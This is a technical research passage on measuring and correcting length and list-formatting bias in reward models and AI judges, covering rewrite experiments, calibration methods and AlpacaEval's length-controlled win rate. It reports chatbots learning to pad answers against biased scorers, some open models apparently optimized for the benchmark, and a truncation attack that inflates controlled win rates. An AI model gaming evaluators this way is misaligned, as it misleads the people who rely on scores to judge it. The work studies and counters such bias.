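The same-length control removes any error common to all targets, but not errors that appear only in longer or shorter versions. These errors usually grow with the size of the length change, because a large expansion requires either new content or heavy repetition. If $e(k)$ rises steadily with $k$, it looks just like a length effect, and a larger sample won't separate the two.

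Whether new content counts as an error depends on the edit the auditor has named. If the edit is padding, any new fact is an error, but if it is adding true detail, only false or irrelevant facts are. The auditor can count distinct claims, false statements, list items and headings at each target length. If the number of claims stays level as padding increases, the assumption is at least plausible.

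Another proposed check is a round trip, in which the auditor rewrites each response to twice its length and back, and separately to half its length and back. Both results have the original length and have gone through two rewrites, so RATE's assumptions imply the same average score. If the round trip through half the length scores 0.4 points lower, the compression probably lost something that the expansion couldn't restore. Equal scores are weaker evidence, because facts added in the doubled version and removed on the way back don't appear in the result.

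### Small edits and large rewrites

Small edits leave less room for off-target changes, but their effects on the score are also small. Suppose length adds 0.2 points per 100 words, and the difference in score between two rewrites of the same response varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for unrelated reasons, such as word choice. These are the sample sizes needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level:

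| Words added | True effect | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 points | 1,225 |
| 200 | 0.40 points | About 13 |

The large rewrite needs far fewer responses for a precise estimate, but it may measure the effect of added facts along with the effect of length. If the rewriter adds no facts when it adds 20 words, but adds facts worth 0.3 points when it adds 200, the large rewrite gives a slope of 0.35 points per 100 words instead of 0.20. Testing more responses makes both estimates more precise, but it doesn't remove this bias from the large-rewrite estimate.

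Precise estimates are inexpensive for reward models. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each, so rewriting 1,225 reviews the same way would cost about $3. Precision is harder to get from AI judges that only pick a winner. A lead of 0.04 points corresponds to a 51 percent chance of winning, and distinguishing that from 50 percent takes nearly 20,000 independent comparisons.

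Making smaller edits doesn't reduce the noise much if the rewriter rephrases the whole answer every time. Having the rewriter return only the sentences to insert or delete, and copying the rest with a program, would remove most of this noise.

Small edits to a response estimate only the slope of the curve near its original length. To estimate the whole curve, an auditor can make small edits to responses of many lengths and add up the slopes. This avoids large rewrites, but the short end of the curve then comes from factual answers and the long end from essays. The auditor can compare this curve with one from large rewrites of a subset of the responses. If the two agree, the content that large rewrites invent or delete probably matters little, but if they disagree, the cause could be either the rewriting or the change in prompts.

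### Lengthening short answers and shortening long ones

Reber and colleagues also report separate effects for responses that start with an attribute and for those that start without it, and they warn that the two can differ substantially. Their printed length examples give these average effects on ArmoRM's score:

| Original responses | Single rewrite | RATE |
|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | +0.029 | +0.004 |
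| Four long answers | +0.009 | 0.000 |

Four examples per row are too few to establish a difference between short and long answers, but there are several reasons to expect one in a larger sample.

The curve may bend, so that the effect of adding words depends on the answer's starting length. For the invented scorer whose scores peak at 400 words, adding 100 words to a 200-word answer raises the score by 0.3 points, and so does cutting 100 words from a 600-word answer. An audit of short answers would therefore show that the scorer rewards length, while an audit of long answers would show the opposite.

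The prompts differ too, since short answers come mostly from factual questions and long ones from essays.

Lengthening and shortening an answer are also different edits, even for a perfect rewriter. A good editor cuts the least useful sentences first, so an answer can lose a quarter of its length but little of its value. Expanding it back to its old length may then add little value or a lot, depending on what the writer adds. RATE doesn't avoid this problem. Its two texts differ by a shortening edit when the original answer was short, because the second text is a shortened copy of the first, and by a lengthening edit when the original was long.

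An auditor could separate these causes by taking a 200-word and a 300-word response to the same prompt and rewriting each to the other's length. As a control, the auditor would also rewrite each response at its original length. Lengthening and shortening would then use the same prompt and cover the same range of lengths, so any remaining difference between their effects must come from the edits or from the content of the originals.

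Whether to report the effect of lengthening or shortening responses depends on the decision. A developer worried that training will teach a chatbot to pad its answers should measure the effect of lengthening short answers. A developer considering an instruction to be concise should measure the effect of shortening the long answers that the chatbot writes now.

### A length instruction as a randomized nudge

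An auditor can add "answer in detail" to a random half of the prompts instead of editing finished responses. Because the assignment is random, the difference in mean score between the two halves is a valid estimate of the instruction's effect, whatever the instruction changed in the responses. Estimating the effect of length alone requires stronger assumptions.

Economists call such a nudge an instrumental variable. Dong and Lee (2023), in *Doubly Robust Identification of Causal Effects of a Continuous Treatment*, use the example of an experiment that randomly encouraged people to sleep longer, in order to study how sleep affects well-being. The standard estimate, the Wald ratio, divides the difference in outcome by the difference in dose. With $Z=1$ for prompts that carry the instruction and $Z=0$ for the rest, it is

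$$\frac{E[S\mid Z=1]-E[S\mid Z=0]}{E[L\mid Z=1]-E[L\mid Z=0]}$$

If the instruction raises the mean score from 5.0 to 5.6 and the mean length from 200 to 350 words, the ratio is 0.4 points per 100 words. It measures an effect of length under four conditions:

- The auditor assigns the instruction at random.
- The instruction changes the average length.
- It never makes a response shorter than it would otherwise have been (monotonicity).
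- It affects the score only by changing the length (the exclusion restriction).

Dong and Lee show that, under these conditions, the ratio is an average of the effects per unit of dose, weighted by how much each unit's dose changed. *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2016) notes that the economists Angrist and Imbens named this quantity the average causal response. The weighting can change the sign of the result. Suppose half the prompts are factual questions, where the instruction adds 20 words and each 100 words lowers the score by 1 point, and the other half are essays, where it adds 280 words and each 100 words raises the score by 0.5 points. The ratio is +0.4 points per 100 words, because most of the added words are in the essays, while the simple average of the two effects is −0.25.

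Monotonicity can fail in practice. In Soumik's filler pairs, about a third of the answers came out shorter after an instruction to elaborate. Suppose an instruction adds 300 words to half the responses and removes 200 words from the other half, and that 100 words are worth 0.1 points in the first half and 0.4 points in the second. The mean score falls by 0.25 points while the mean length rises by 50 words. The ratio is −0.5 points per 100 words, although extra words raise the score of every response.

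Researchers studying people can't check monotonicity directly, because they see each person either with the encouragement or without it, never both. Dong and Lee point out that researchers can still test whether, at every length, the share of units above that length is at least as high with the encouragement as without it, as monotonicity requires. An auditor can go further by sampling many responses to each prompt with and without the instruction. If the instruction makes answers to some kinds of prompt shorter, the auditor can analyze those prompts separately.

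Dong and Lee also give an estimate that remains valid if monotonicity fails, as long as units keep roughly the same rank. For text, this means that responses that would be among the longest without the instruction tend to be among the longest with it. The estimate compares scores and lengths at each rank and then averages the results.

The exclusion restriction is the hardest condition to meet, because "answer in detail" is a request for more content as well as more words. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a similar assumption in experiments on readers, that a feature of a text affects only those who notice it. The paper warns that this assumption can fail because readers may respond to a feature without noticing it.

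Scoring can introduce another violation if the scorer's input includes the instruction, because a long answer may then score higher for following it. The auditor should therefore give the scorer the original prompt, without the instruction, in both groups.

Dividing by the change in length is easiest to defend in the rewriting grid, where the requested length is the nudge. Each rewrite starts from a fixed text, every response receives every target length, and the instruction forbids other changes. The restriction then requires only that a larger target doesn't change anything besides length, which is much safer to assume for small edits than for doublings.

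If the exclusion restriction fails, the ratio still describes the points gained per 100 words that this particular instruction adds, including the value of the content that comes with them. Other instructions may have different ratios, so the auditor can compare "answer in detail", "use about 400 words" and "repeat your main points". Widely different ratios suggest that at least one instruction affects the score through something other than length, although they could also arise because the instructions lengthen different responses. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* fits a line to mean scores and lengths under instructions that ask for different levels of verbosity. The line's slope measures the effect of length alone only if the exclusion restriction holds for all of those instructions.

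## What shapes have been measured

Most published curves of score against length come from existing responses, so they show only associations. Experiments that deliberately change length usually compare just two versions of each response, which gives the direction of an effect but not its shape. For several reward models, the direction differs between the two kinds of evidence.

### Curves fitted to existing scores

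The simplest way to draw a curve is to average the scores of responses with similar lengths. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, introduced a smoother version for correcting reward models without retraining them. It needs only a list of lengths and scores, and it uses locally weighted regression, which fits a separate straight line around each response:

1. For a response of length $\ell_i$, take the share $f$ of all responses whose lengths are closest to it. This share is the bandwidth.
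2. Give each of them a weight that falls with its distance from $\ell_i$, where $d_i$ is the distance to the farthest one:

$$w_{ij}=\left(1-\left(\frac{|\ell_i-\ell_j|}{d_i}\right)^3\right)^3$$

3. Fit a weighted line to their scores. Its value at $\ell_i$ is the height of the curve, $\hat r(\ell_i)$.
4. Reduce the weight of responses whose scores are far from the curve, and refit it a few times, so that a few extreme scores can't distort it.

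A response halfway to the edge of the neighborhood gets a weight of 0.67, and one nine-tenths of the way gets 0.02. The corrected score is the original score minus the curve:

$$r_i^{\text{corrected}}=r_i-\hat r(\ell_i)$$

Suppose a 200-word answer scores 4.0 and a 500-word answer scores 4.6, and the curve's values at those lengths are 3.5 and 4.3. Subtracting these values gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.3, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

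Huang and colleagues used a bandwidth of one-third for datasets of about 150,000 and 300,000 responses. They used 0.9 for the benchmark RewardBench because some lengths were rare among its only 5,970 responses, which come in pairs with a known better answer.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit the curve relating length to reward while training the reward model. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages. The first is ordinary training on human preferences, during which the reward model learns to score longer responses higher.

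In the next stage, a small network of about 6,400 parameters learns to predict the reward from the number of tokens alone. The length is first encoded as 32 values, its sines and cosines at different frequencies, which makes it easier for the network to learn a nonlinear relationship. Training maximizes the correlation between the network's predictions $\hat r(\ell)$ and the actual rewards. The best possible prediction is therefore the mean reward at each length, but correlation ignores scale, so training determines the curve's shape but not its height in reward points.

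The last stage trains the reward model to predict human choices while removing its correlation with the fitted curve. It minimizes

$$|\rho(r,\hat r(\ell))|+\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which is high when the reward model gives low probability to the responses people chose. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. Without this alternation, the reward model could lose its correlation with the old curve while keeping a length preference of a different shape.

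For a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted curve of score against length rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. It was much flatter after that and in some cases fell slightly. The curve shows an association that isn't adjusted for prompt or content, so the steep part might reflect a reward for extra words, lower quality in very short replies, or both. The training data are chat replies, and the responses this reward model selected in a later test averaged about 150 tokens, so the curve is weak evidence about 600-word essays.

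Flattening of this kind is what a logarithmic scale assumes. The gains per doubling of length that Ansari and colleagues found in their 2026 study of medical judging differ between tasks:

| Task | Places gained, out of eight answers | Points gained, on a scale of 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical questions | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| Consultations, 2 turns | 1.66 | 0.68 |
| Consultations, 4 turns | 2.83 | 1.15 |
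| Consultations, 6 turns | 3.00 | 1.23 |
| Consultations, 8 turns | 2.70 | 1.15 |

These are adjusted associations, and Ansari and colleagues say the judges may be rewarding added detail, unnecessary verbosity or both. The confidence intervals for conversations of four, six and eight turns overlap, so the clearest difference is between those conversations and the shorter tasks.

With only one coefficient per task, we can't tell whether the first doubling of length matters more than the next, but the effect can't stay constant as answers keep getting longer. At three places per doubling, an answer four times as long would gain six places, which is impossible for an answer already in the top half. On the clinical questions, the best model's rubric scores averaged 4.6 out of 5, so at 0.59 points per doubling, they would reach the maximum before the answers doubled in length.

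### How much the shape matters

Zhao and colleagues compared FiMi-RM with two corrections that assume a straight-line relationship between length and reward. One subtracts a fixed penalty per unit of length. The other, ODIN, trains a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length. The accuracy columns below give the percentage of pairs in which the reward model agreed with the human choice. For the last two columns, a chatbot wrote eight responses to each prompt and the reward model picked one. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the length of the selected responses.

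| Reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen response longer | Accuracy, chosen response shorter | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 68.3 | 638 |
| Fixed penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 620 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 71.4 | 512 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 543 |

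FiMi-RM narrowed the gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 points to 8, while the linear corrections left gaps of 19 and 21. With Gemma2-9B, the gap fell from 33 points to 3, and the selected responses shrank from 756 characters to 534. When Zhao and colleagues used the Qwen reward models to label training data for a chatbot, the chatbot's answers averaged 757 characters with FiMi-RM, 980 with the fixed penalty and 1,044 with ODIN. FiMi-RM also gave the highest length-controlled win rate.

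Fitting the curve repeatedly during training seems to have helped more than fitting its exact shape. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line and kept the rest of the training the same, the length-controlled win rate was 71.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the full method. Chance could explain the difference, because a win rate near 72 percent on a benchmark of 805 prompts can have a standard error of up to 1.6 points. A polynomial scored 67.1 percent, worse than no correction.

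On RewardBench, Huang and colleagues' correction raised the average accuracy of 33 reward models by 2.7 to 3.0 points at every bandwidth from 0.1 to 1.0. A narrow bandwidth can follow small bends that a wide one smooths away, so the similar gains suggest that those bends had little effect on accuracy.

They also used corrected rewards to train chatbots. A Llama 3 8B chatbot trained with one reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 41.0 percent with the original rewards, 48.4 percent with a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character, and 50.5 percent with the fitted curve. For a Gemma 2 9B chatbot trained with another reward model, the corresponding rates were 62.8, 67.5 and 69.5 percent. In both cases, the fixed penalty achieved most of the fitted curve's improvement. Its main weakness is that reward models use different scales, so 0.001 points can be a large deduction for one model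 and a negligible one for another. A fitted curve adapts to the scale automatically.

The shape still matters when an audit must predict the effect of a large rewrite, not just rank eight drafts of similar length.

### What subtracting the curve removes

Suppose each reward is the sum of a part that reflects quality, $q$, and a bonus $b$ that depends only on length. The fitted curve then estimates

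$$E[r\mid L=\ell]=E[q\mid L=\ell]+b(\ell)$$

Huang and colleagues assume that average quality is the same at every length, which would mean the curve contains only the length bonus. If good answers are longer, the curve also contains the difference in quality, and subtracting the curve removes both.

For example, a scorer with no length bonus might give 100-word answers an average of 3 points and 400-word answers an average of 5, because the longer ones cover more of the question. The fitted curve rises by 2 points between those lengths, and after the correction a typical answer scores zero at either length. The correction has biased the scorer against long answers, so a short answer that originally scored 3.5 now beats a long one that scored 5.

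FiMi-RM carries the same risk, because it penalizes any correlation between reward and the fitted curve. The Bradley–Terry loss works against this penalty, since the reward model still has to predict human choices, but it doesn't separate the two causes either. During the last stage of training, this loss rose from 0.530 to 0.566. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to the model no longer using length as a shortcut, since the chosen response is longer in about 58 percent of pairs. Accuracy on those pairs fell from 80.7 to 73.6 percent, which fits that explanation but would also fit a reward model that had stopped giving credit for useful detail. They acknowledge that people often have good reason to prefer more detailed answers and that the ideal correlation may not be zero.

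Huang and colleagues propose multiplying the fitted curve by a constant before subtracting it. A constant below one leaves some of the association between length and score in place. Choosing the constant requires knowing how quality varies with length, which can't be inferred from lengths and scores alone.

On RewardBench, the best constant was 1.4, so accuracy was highest when the correction removed more than the whole association. This is probably because of the benchmark itself, where always picking the shorter response gives 60 percent accuracy, and about 90 percent on the hardest chat questions. A correction that favors short answers will therefore tend to raise accuracy on RewardBench even if the reward model had no length bias.

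A curve fitted to many prompts at once also confounds differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues tested the calibration on five reward models, with 64 candidate responses to each AlpacaEval prompt. It reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses, but increased it from 0.10 to 0.12 among responses to the same prompt. For one small reward model, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23.

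On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the calibration had the opposite effect. It gave one reward model a correlation of +0.13 with length among answers to the same problem, where there had been almost none. The pooled curve must have sloped downward, perhaps because hard problems have longer solutions and lower scores. Subtracting that curve gave longer solutions a bonus. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions, average accuracy fell from 62.1 percent without the calibration to 61.2 percent with it.

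A developer who uses a reward model to choose among drafts for one prompt should therefore fit the curve with a separate intercept for each prompt.

### Rewrites that reverse the sign

Fein and colleagues intervened on length in the comparison of 171-word and 477-word GSM8K solutions described earlier. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one of about 184 words. The last column below shows the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark with more varied prompts.

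| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | +0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.27 |

For the four newer reward models, longer responses scored higher in existing data, but lengthening a correct solution made it less likely to win. For the older model, longer responses scored higher in both the existing data and the rewrites. It did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, so its 83.7 percent accuracy reflects a preference for length rather than an ability to check mathematics.

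Several things could explain the disagreement. Longer responses on RewardBench 2 may simply be better. The prompts also differ, and a reward model may reward length in an essay and penalize it in arithmetic. Scores might also rise and then fall as length increases on the same prompts, with a peak below 477 words. Measurements at only two lengths don't show whether a decline is steady or starts late. The rewrites also added explanation and context, so they don't isolate the effect of length.

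Developers trained the newer models on curated data to stop them from preferring verbose answers, and these models now sometimes choose a concise wrong answer over a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection. A correction that assumes a positive association between length and score would deduct points from long answers and make this error more common.

Their own correction works inside the reward model. A reward model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and calculates the reward from it. Fein and colleagues subtract the average activation for concise solutions from the average for verbose ones. This gives a direction $p$, which they scale to length one. They then remove the part of every activation $h$ that lies along it:

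$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The formula doesn't include the number of words, but the change in score it produces grows with length. On RewardBench 2, the older model loses more points the longer the response is, and the correlation between its scores and length drops from 0.61 to 0.07. Most of the newer models gain more points the longer the response is, and for two of them the gain is roughly linear. The AllenAI model's scores change little up to 2,000 characters and rise more after that. These curves show how the size of the correction varies with length across existing responses, not what would happen if someone lengthened a particular response.

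The correction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2 to 75.5 percent and left its accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. It also raised the correlation between the model's scores and response length on RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44. An auditor who looked only at that correlation would conclude that the length bias had worsened.

With 64 candidates per prompt, the method reduced the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.08 to 0.01 on GSM8K. Accuracy in picking the best of 64 solutions was 62.8 percent with the method and 62.1 percent without it. On AlpacaEval, the comparison with the fitted curve gives this method some advantage, because Fein and colleagues calculated the direction from the longest and shortest responses to each prompt, while the curve was fitted to all prompts pooled together.

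### The first list item and the ones after it

Because the first item turns prose into a list and later ones only lengthen it, a simple response curve for lists has two parts. If $m(n)$ is the mean score with $n$ items, then

$$m(n)-m(0)=\beta+\gamma\,(n-1)\qquad\text{for } n\ge 1$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of having any list and $\gamma$ is the effect of each further item. Lists with a single item are rare, so an auditor may prefer to start at two. The effect of further items could also bend, in which case $\gamma$ would vary with $n$.

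Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured the two parts together. They removed the list formatting from responses and had seven scorers compare the versions with and without it, using 200 pairs. This intervention keeps the content nearly fixed. A scorer indifferent to list formatting would choose the list version half the time.

| Scorer | Win rate of the version with the list |
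|---|---|
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 93.5% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.8% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.8% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 68.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 50.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 50.0% |

OffsetBias is NCSOFT's debiased version of FsfairX, but its preference for lists was stronger than that of the original.

These win rates average over however many items the lists had. Suppose every list had six items. A scorer that gives 0.6 points for any list, regardless of length, would add 0.6 points to each response. So would a scorer that gives 0.1 points per item, so the test can't distinguish them. But a chatbot trained against the first scorer would gain no points by writing more than one item, while a chatbot trained against the second would keep adding items.

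Splitting the pairs by list length would help. In this example, one scorer would add 0.6 points for a list of either three or twelve items, while the other would add 0.3 points for three items and 1.2 for twelve. However, longer lists may occur on different kinds of prompt, so a difference between the groups would not be conclusive.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a small amount of training data can create a preference for lists. They deleted every response with a list from the preference data, and a reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51 percent of the time. They then added pairs in which only the preferred response had a list. Adding pairs equal to 0.14 percent of the data raised the rate to 71.5 percent, and adding 1.4 percent raised it to 79.5 percent. These pairs contrast a list with no list, so they may have taught the reward model only the first part of the curve.

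Zhang and colleagues corrected for the number of list items by penalizing its correlation with the reward model's quality score during training. The model's win rate for lists fell from 92.5 to 54 percent. They had to skip the penalty for training batches in which no response had a list, because the correlation is undefined when every count is zero. This result also doesn't separate the effect of having a list from the effect of the number of items, since the two are correlated.

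Huang and colleagues applied their local regression to the total number of headers, lists and bold phrases in a response. Correcting for this count raised accuracy on RewardBench by 1.9 points on average, compared with 2.9 for correcting for length and 2.6 for correcting for both. Their method assumes that the bias changes slowly as the count rises, which would be false if the bias jumped between zero items and one. With a bandwidth of 0.9, the line fitted at one item would also use most of the responses with none, and would turn a sudden step into a gentle slope.

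Soumik's comparison of prose with markdown likewise tested only whether formatting was present, and public leaderboards reduce the effect of lists to a single coefficient. None of these studies has measured how scores change across the full range from no list items to many. An auditor could do so by taking answers of twelve short sentences and formatting each answer as plain prose and as lists of two, three, four, six and twelve items. The words would stay the same in every version, so any change in score would come from the formatting.

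## How length-controlled win rates are computed

The corrections for reward models subtract a fitted curve from each response's score. An AI judge that compares two answers gives only a probability that one is better, so neither answer has its own score to correct. Dubois and colleagues instead correct for length within a regression that predicts the judge's preference. They use it to estimate how often a model would beat the baseline if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This length-controlled win rate became AlpacaEval's default on March 12, 2024, although the benchmark still shows the raw rate.

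### The regression and its three terms

Each of the 805 instructions supplies one comparison between the tested model and the baseline. For instruction $x$, the regression predicts that the tested model wins with probability

$$P_x=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_x-\ell^{\,b}_x}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{\psi\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

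This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in reward split into three parts.

The model term $\theta$ measures, in log-odds, how good the tested model is relative to the baseline. When $\theta$ and the other two terms are zero, the tested model has an even chance of winning.

In the length term, $\ell_x$ and $\ell^{\,b}_x$ are the lengths of the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of their differences. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length is associated with winning. Each tested model has its own $\phi$, so the same judge can appear to have a strong length preference in one model's regression and none in another's.

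The instruction term adjusts for the baseline being easier to beat on some instructions than on others. Dubois and colleagues first estimate this difficulty, $\gamma_x$, in a joint regression on all of the more than 120 models then on the leaderboard, with the multiplier $\psi$ fixed at one. They then freeze $\gamma_x$ and fit only $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

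The fit also includes a weak penalty on large values of $\phi$. When a model's losses could be explained by either short answers or bad ones, the penalty shifts the fit toward bad answers as the explanation.

The last step drops the length term and averages the predictions over the $N$ instructions:

$$\text{controlled win rate}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{x}\sigma(\theta+\psi\,\gamma_x)$$

The length-controlled win rate keeps the main properties of an ordinary win rate. The baseline gets 50 percent against itself, and two models' win rates against each other sum to 100 percent. The fitted terms also predict how any two models on the leaderboard would do against each other.

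Suppose a model has $\theta=-0.4$ and $\phi=0.8$, and every standardized length difference equals 1. If we ignore the instruction term, the log-odds of winning are $-0.4+0.8\times0.76=0.21$, which gives a raw win rate of 55 percent. At equal length the length term is zero and the log-odds are $-0.4$, so the length-controlled win rate is 40 percent.

Now suppose the instruction term is $+1$ on half the instructions and $-1$ on the other half:

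| Instructions | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 55.2% | 40.1% | 15.1 points |
| Easier half | 77.0% | 64.6% | 12.4 points |
| Harder half | 31.2% | 19.8% | 11.4 points |
| Average of the two halves | 54.1% | 42.2% | 11.9 points |

The length coefficient is the same in every row, but it changes a win rate less when that rate is far from 50 percent. The difference between the raw and controlled rates therefore isn't a stable measure of how strongly length affects the judge's choices.

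### A comparison of models, not an effect of length

The controlled rate of 40 percent compares two models at equal length. It does not measure how lengthening an answer would change its score. If this model's answers had all been as long as the baseline's, its raw and controlled rates would both be 40 percent, however strongly the judge preferred long answers.

AlpacaEval's documentation describes the method as estimating a controlled direct effect. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* defines this as the average change in an outcome when the exposure changes but a mediator, a variable through which the exposure acts, stays at a fixed level. Here, the exposure is which model wrote the answer, the mediator is the length difference, and the outcome is the judge's preference. The baseline scores 50 percent against itself, so the controlled direct effect in the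 example is −10 points.

This interpretation holds only if no unmeasured factor affects both the choice of model and the judge's preference, and none affects both length and preference. The benchmark largely guarantees the first condition, because every model answers the same instructions and the judge sees the two answers in random order. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* notes that the second condition usually fails, because researchers randomize the exposure but not the mediator, which here is length. For example, including an important exception makes an answer both longer and better.

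When both conditions hold, *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* gives a formula for the effect at mediator level $m$, with outcome $Y$, exposure $X$, mediator $M$ and covariates $C$:

$$\text{CDE}(m)=\sum_c\big\{E[Y\mid X=1,M=m,C=c]-E[Y\mid X=0,M=m,C=c]\big\}\,P(C=c)$$

This is regression standardization, the same averaging of predictions that gives a response curve. In AlpacaEval, $C$ is the instruction's difficulty, $m$ is a length difference of zero, and the second expectation is always 50 percent.

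Each model answers each instruction only once, so its length coefficient is estimated entirely by comparing different instructions and can be confounded with how well the model handles them. Suppose a judge ignores length and a model is better at essays than at factual questions. The model wins 40 percent of the factual comparisons, with answers as long as the baseline's, and 60 percent of the essay comparisons, with much longer answers. With equal numbers of each, the raw win rate is 50 percent, and the controlled rate should be the same. But the regression attributes the whole difference to length and gives a controlled rate of 40 percent. The instruction term would help only if other models also did better on the essays, because $\gamma_x$ is the same for all models. Sampling several answers per instruction and comparing them with each other would remove this problem, but not the confounding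 between an answer's length and its content.

An analyst could measure content, for example by counting correct claims. But adding that count to the regression as an ordinary covariate would hide part of what makes one model better than another, since a better model includes more correct claims. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* treats such a variable as an intermediate confounder, meaning one that the exposure (here, the model) affects. The analyst can predict preference from model, length and content, then average over the content each model produces. This works only if length does not affect content in turn. That condition holds when a chatbot writes a longer response because it has more content to include, but not when it aims for 400 words and adds content to reach that length.

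### When one model always writes more

The regression learns about length from instructions on which the length difference varies. Suppose the length term's hyperbolic tangent is 0.76 for every instruction, as in the example. Then all of these fits predict the same raw win rate:

| Model term $\theta$ | Length coefficient $\phi$ | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.21 | 0 | 55% | 55% |
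| −0.40 | 0.80 | 55% | 40% |
| −1.00 | 1.59 | 55% | 27% |

They fit the data equally well, so the result depends on the penalty. If the penalty applies only to $\phi$, the fit gives the first row, however weak the penalty is, and the model keeps its entire advantage from length.

Dividing the length differences by their standard deviation gives them a standard deviation of one, but the hyperbolic tangent can still flatten that variation. If a model's answers are on average 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 300, most differences fall between 400 and 1,600 characters. The hyperbolic tangent's output then ranges only from 0.87 to 1.00, and the controlled win rate depends on extrapolating to a length difference of zero. For Chatbot Arena, LMSYS (2024) instead divides the difference by the combined length of both answers, but no choice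 of scale can make up for the lack of short answers.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) argues in its appendix that AlpacaEval can't reliably estimate a length-controlled win rate for a model that always writes more than the baseline, and that the benchmark doesn't check for this. A simple check would be to publish the share of instructions on which the tested model's answer was shorter than the baseline's, and the number on which the two lengths were within 10 percent of each other. If both are near zero, the controlled rate is based mostly on assumption rather than data.

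The penalty is meant to counter a related attack, in which an attacker keeps the few answers that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cuts all the others to a few characters. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are left intact and win 80 percent of the time, while the truncated ones win 1 percent of the time. The raw win rate is about 5 percent, but a regression without a penalty would predict a controlled rate of about 80 percent, because answers of the baseline's length usually win.

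When Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7 percent. The length-controlled rate was 25.9 percent without the penalty and 12.2 percent with it. The penalty removed more than half of the gain from the attack, but the controlled rate was still more than three times the raw rate. They found that the penalty made no noticeable difference to the scores of models evaluated without the attack. A stronger penalty would stop more of the attack but would also leave more of the length effect in those models' scores.

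### The evidence from 2024

Dubois and colleagues tried the concise and detailed prompts on six models, including the baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that also served as the judge.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
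| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

For the baseline model, the correction reduced the range from 41 points to 10. It worked almost perfectly for Mixtral and less well for Claude 2.1, which could still gain 5 points by writing more. With the detailed prompt, Claude 2.1 scored as high as the standard version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

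The correction also reordered the leaderboard. That version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, compared with the baseline's 2,049, and it gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent. A Mistral-based model whose answers were each the best of 16 drafts averaged 2,616 characters. Its win rate fell from 34.9 to 30.0 percent, and it lost 8 places. Models from commercial developers generally gave shorter answers and gained, while the largest losses were among open models trained with human feedback. Some of those open models may have been optimized for the benchmark.

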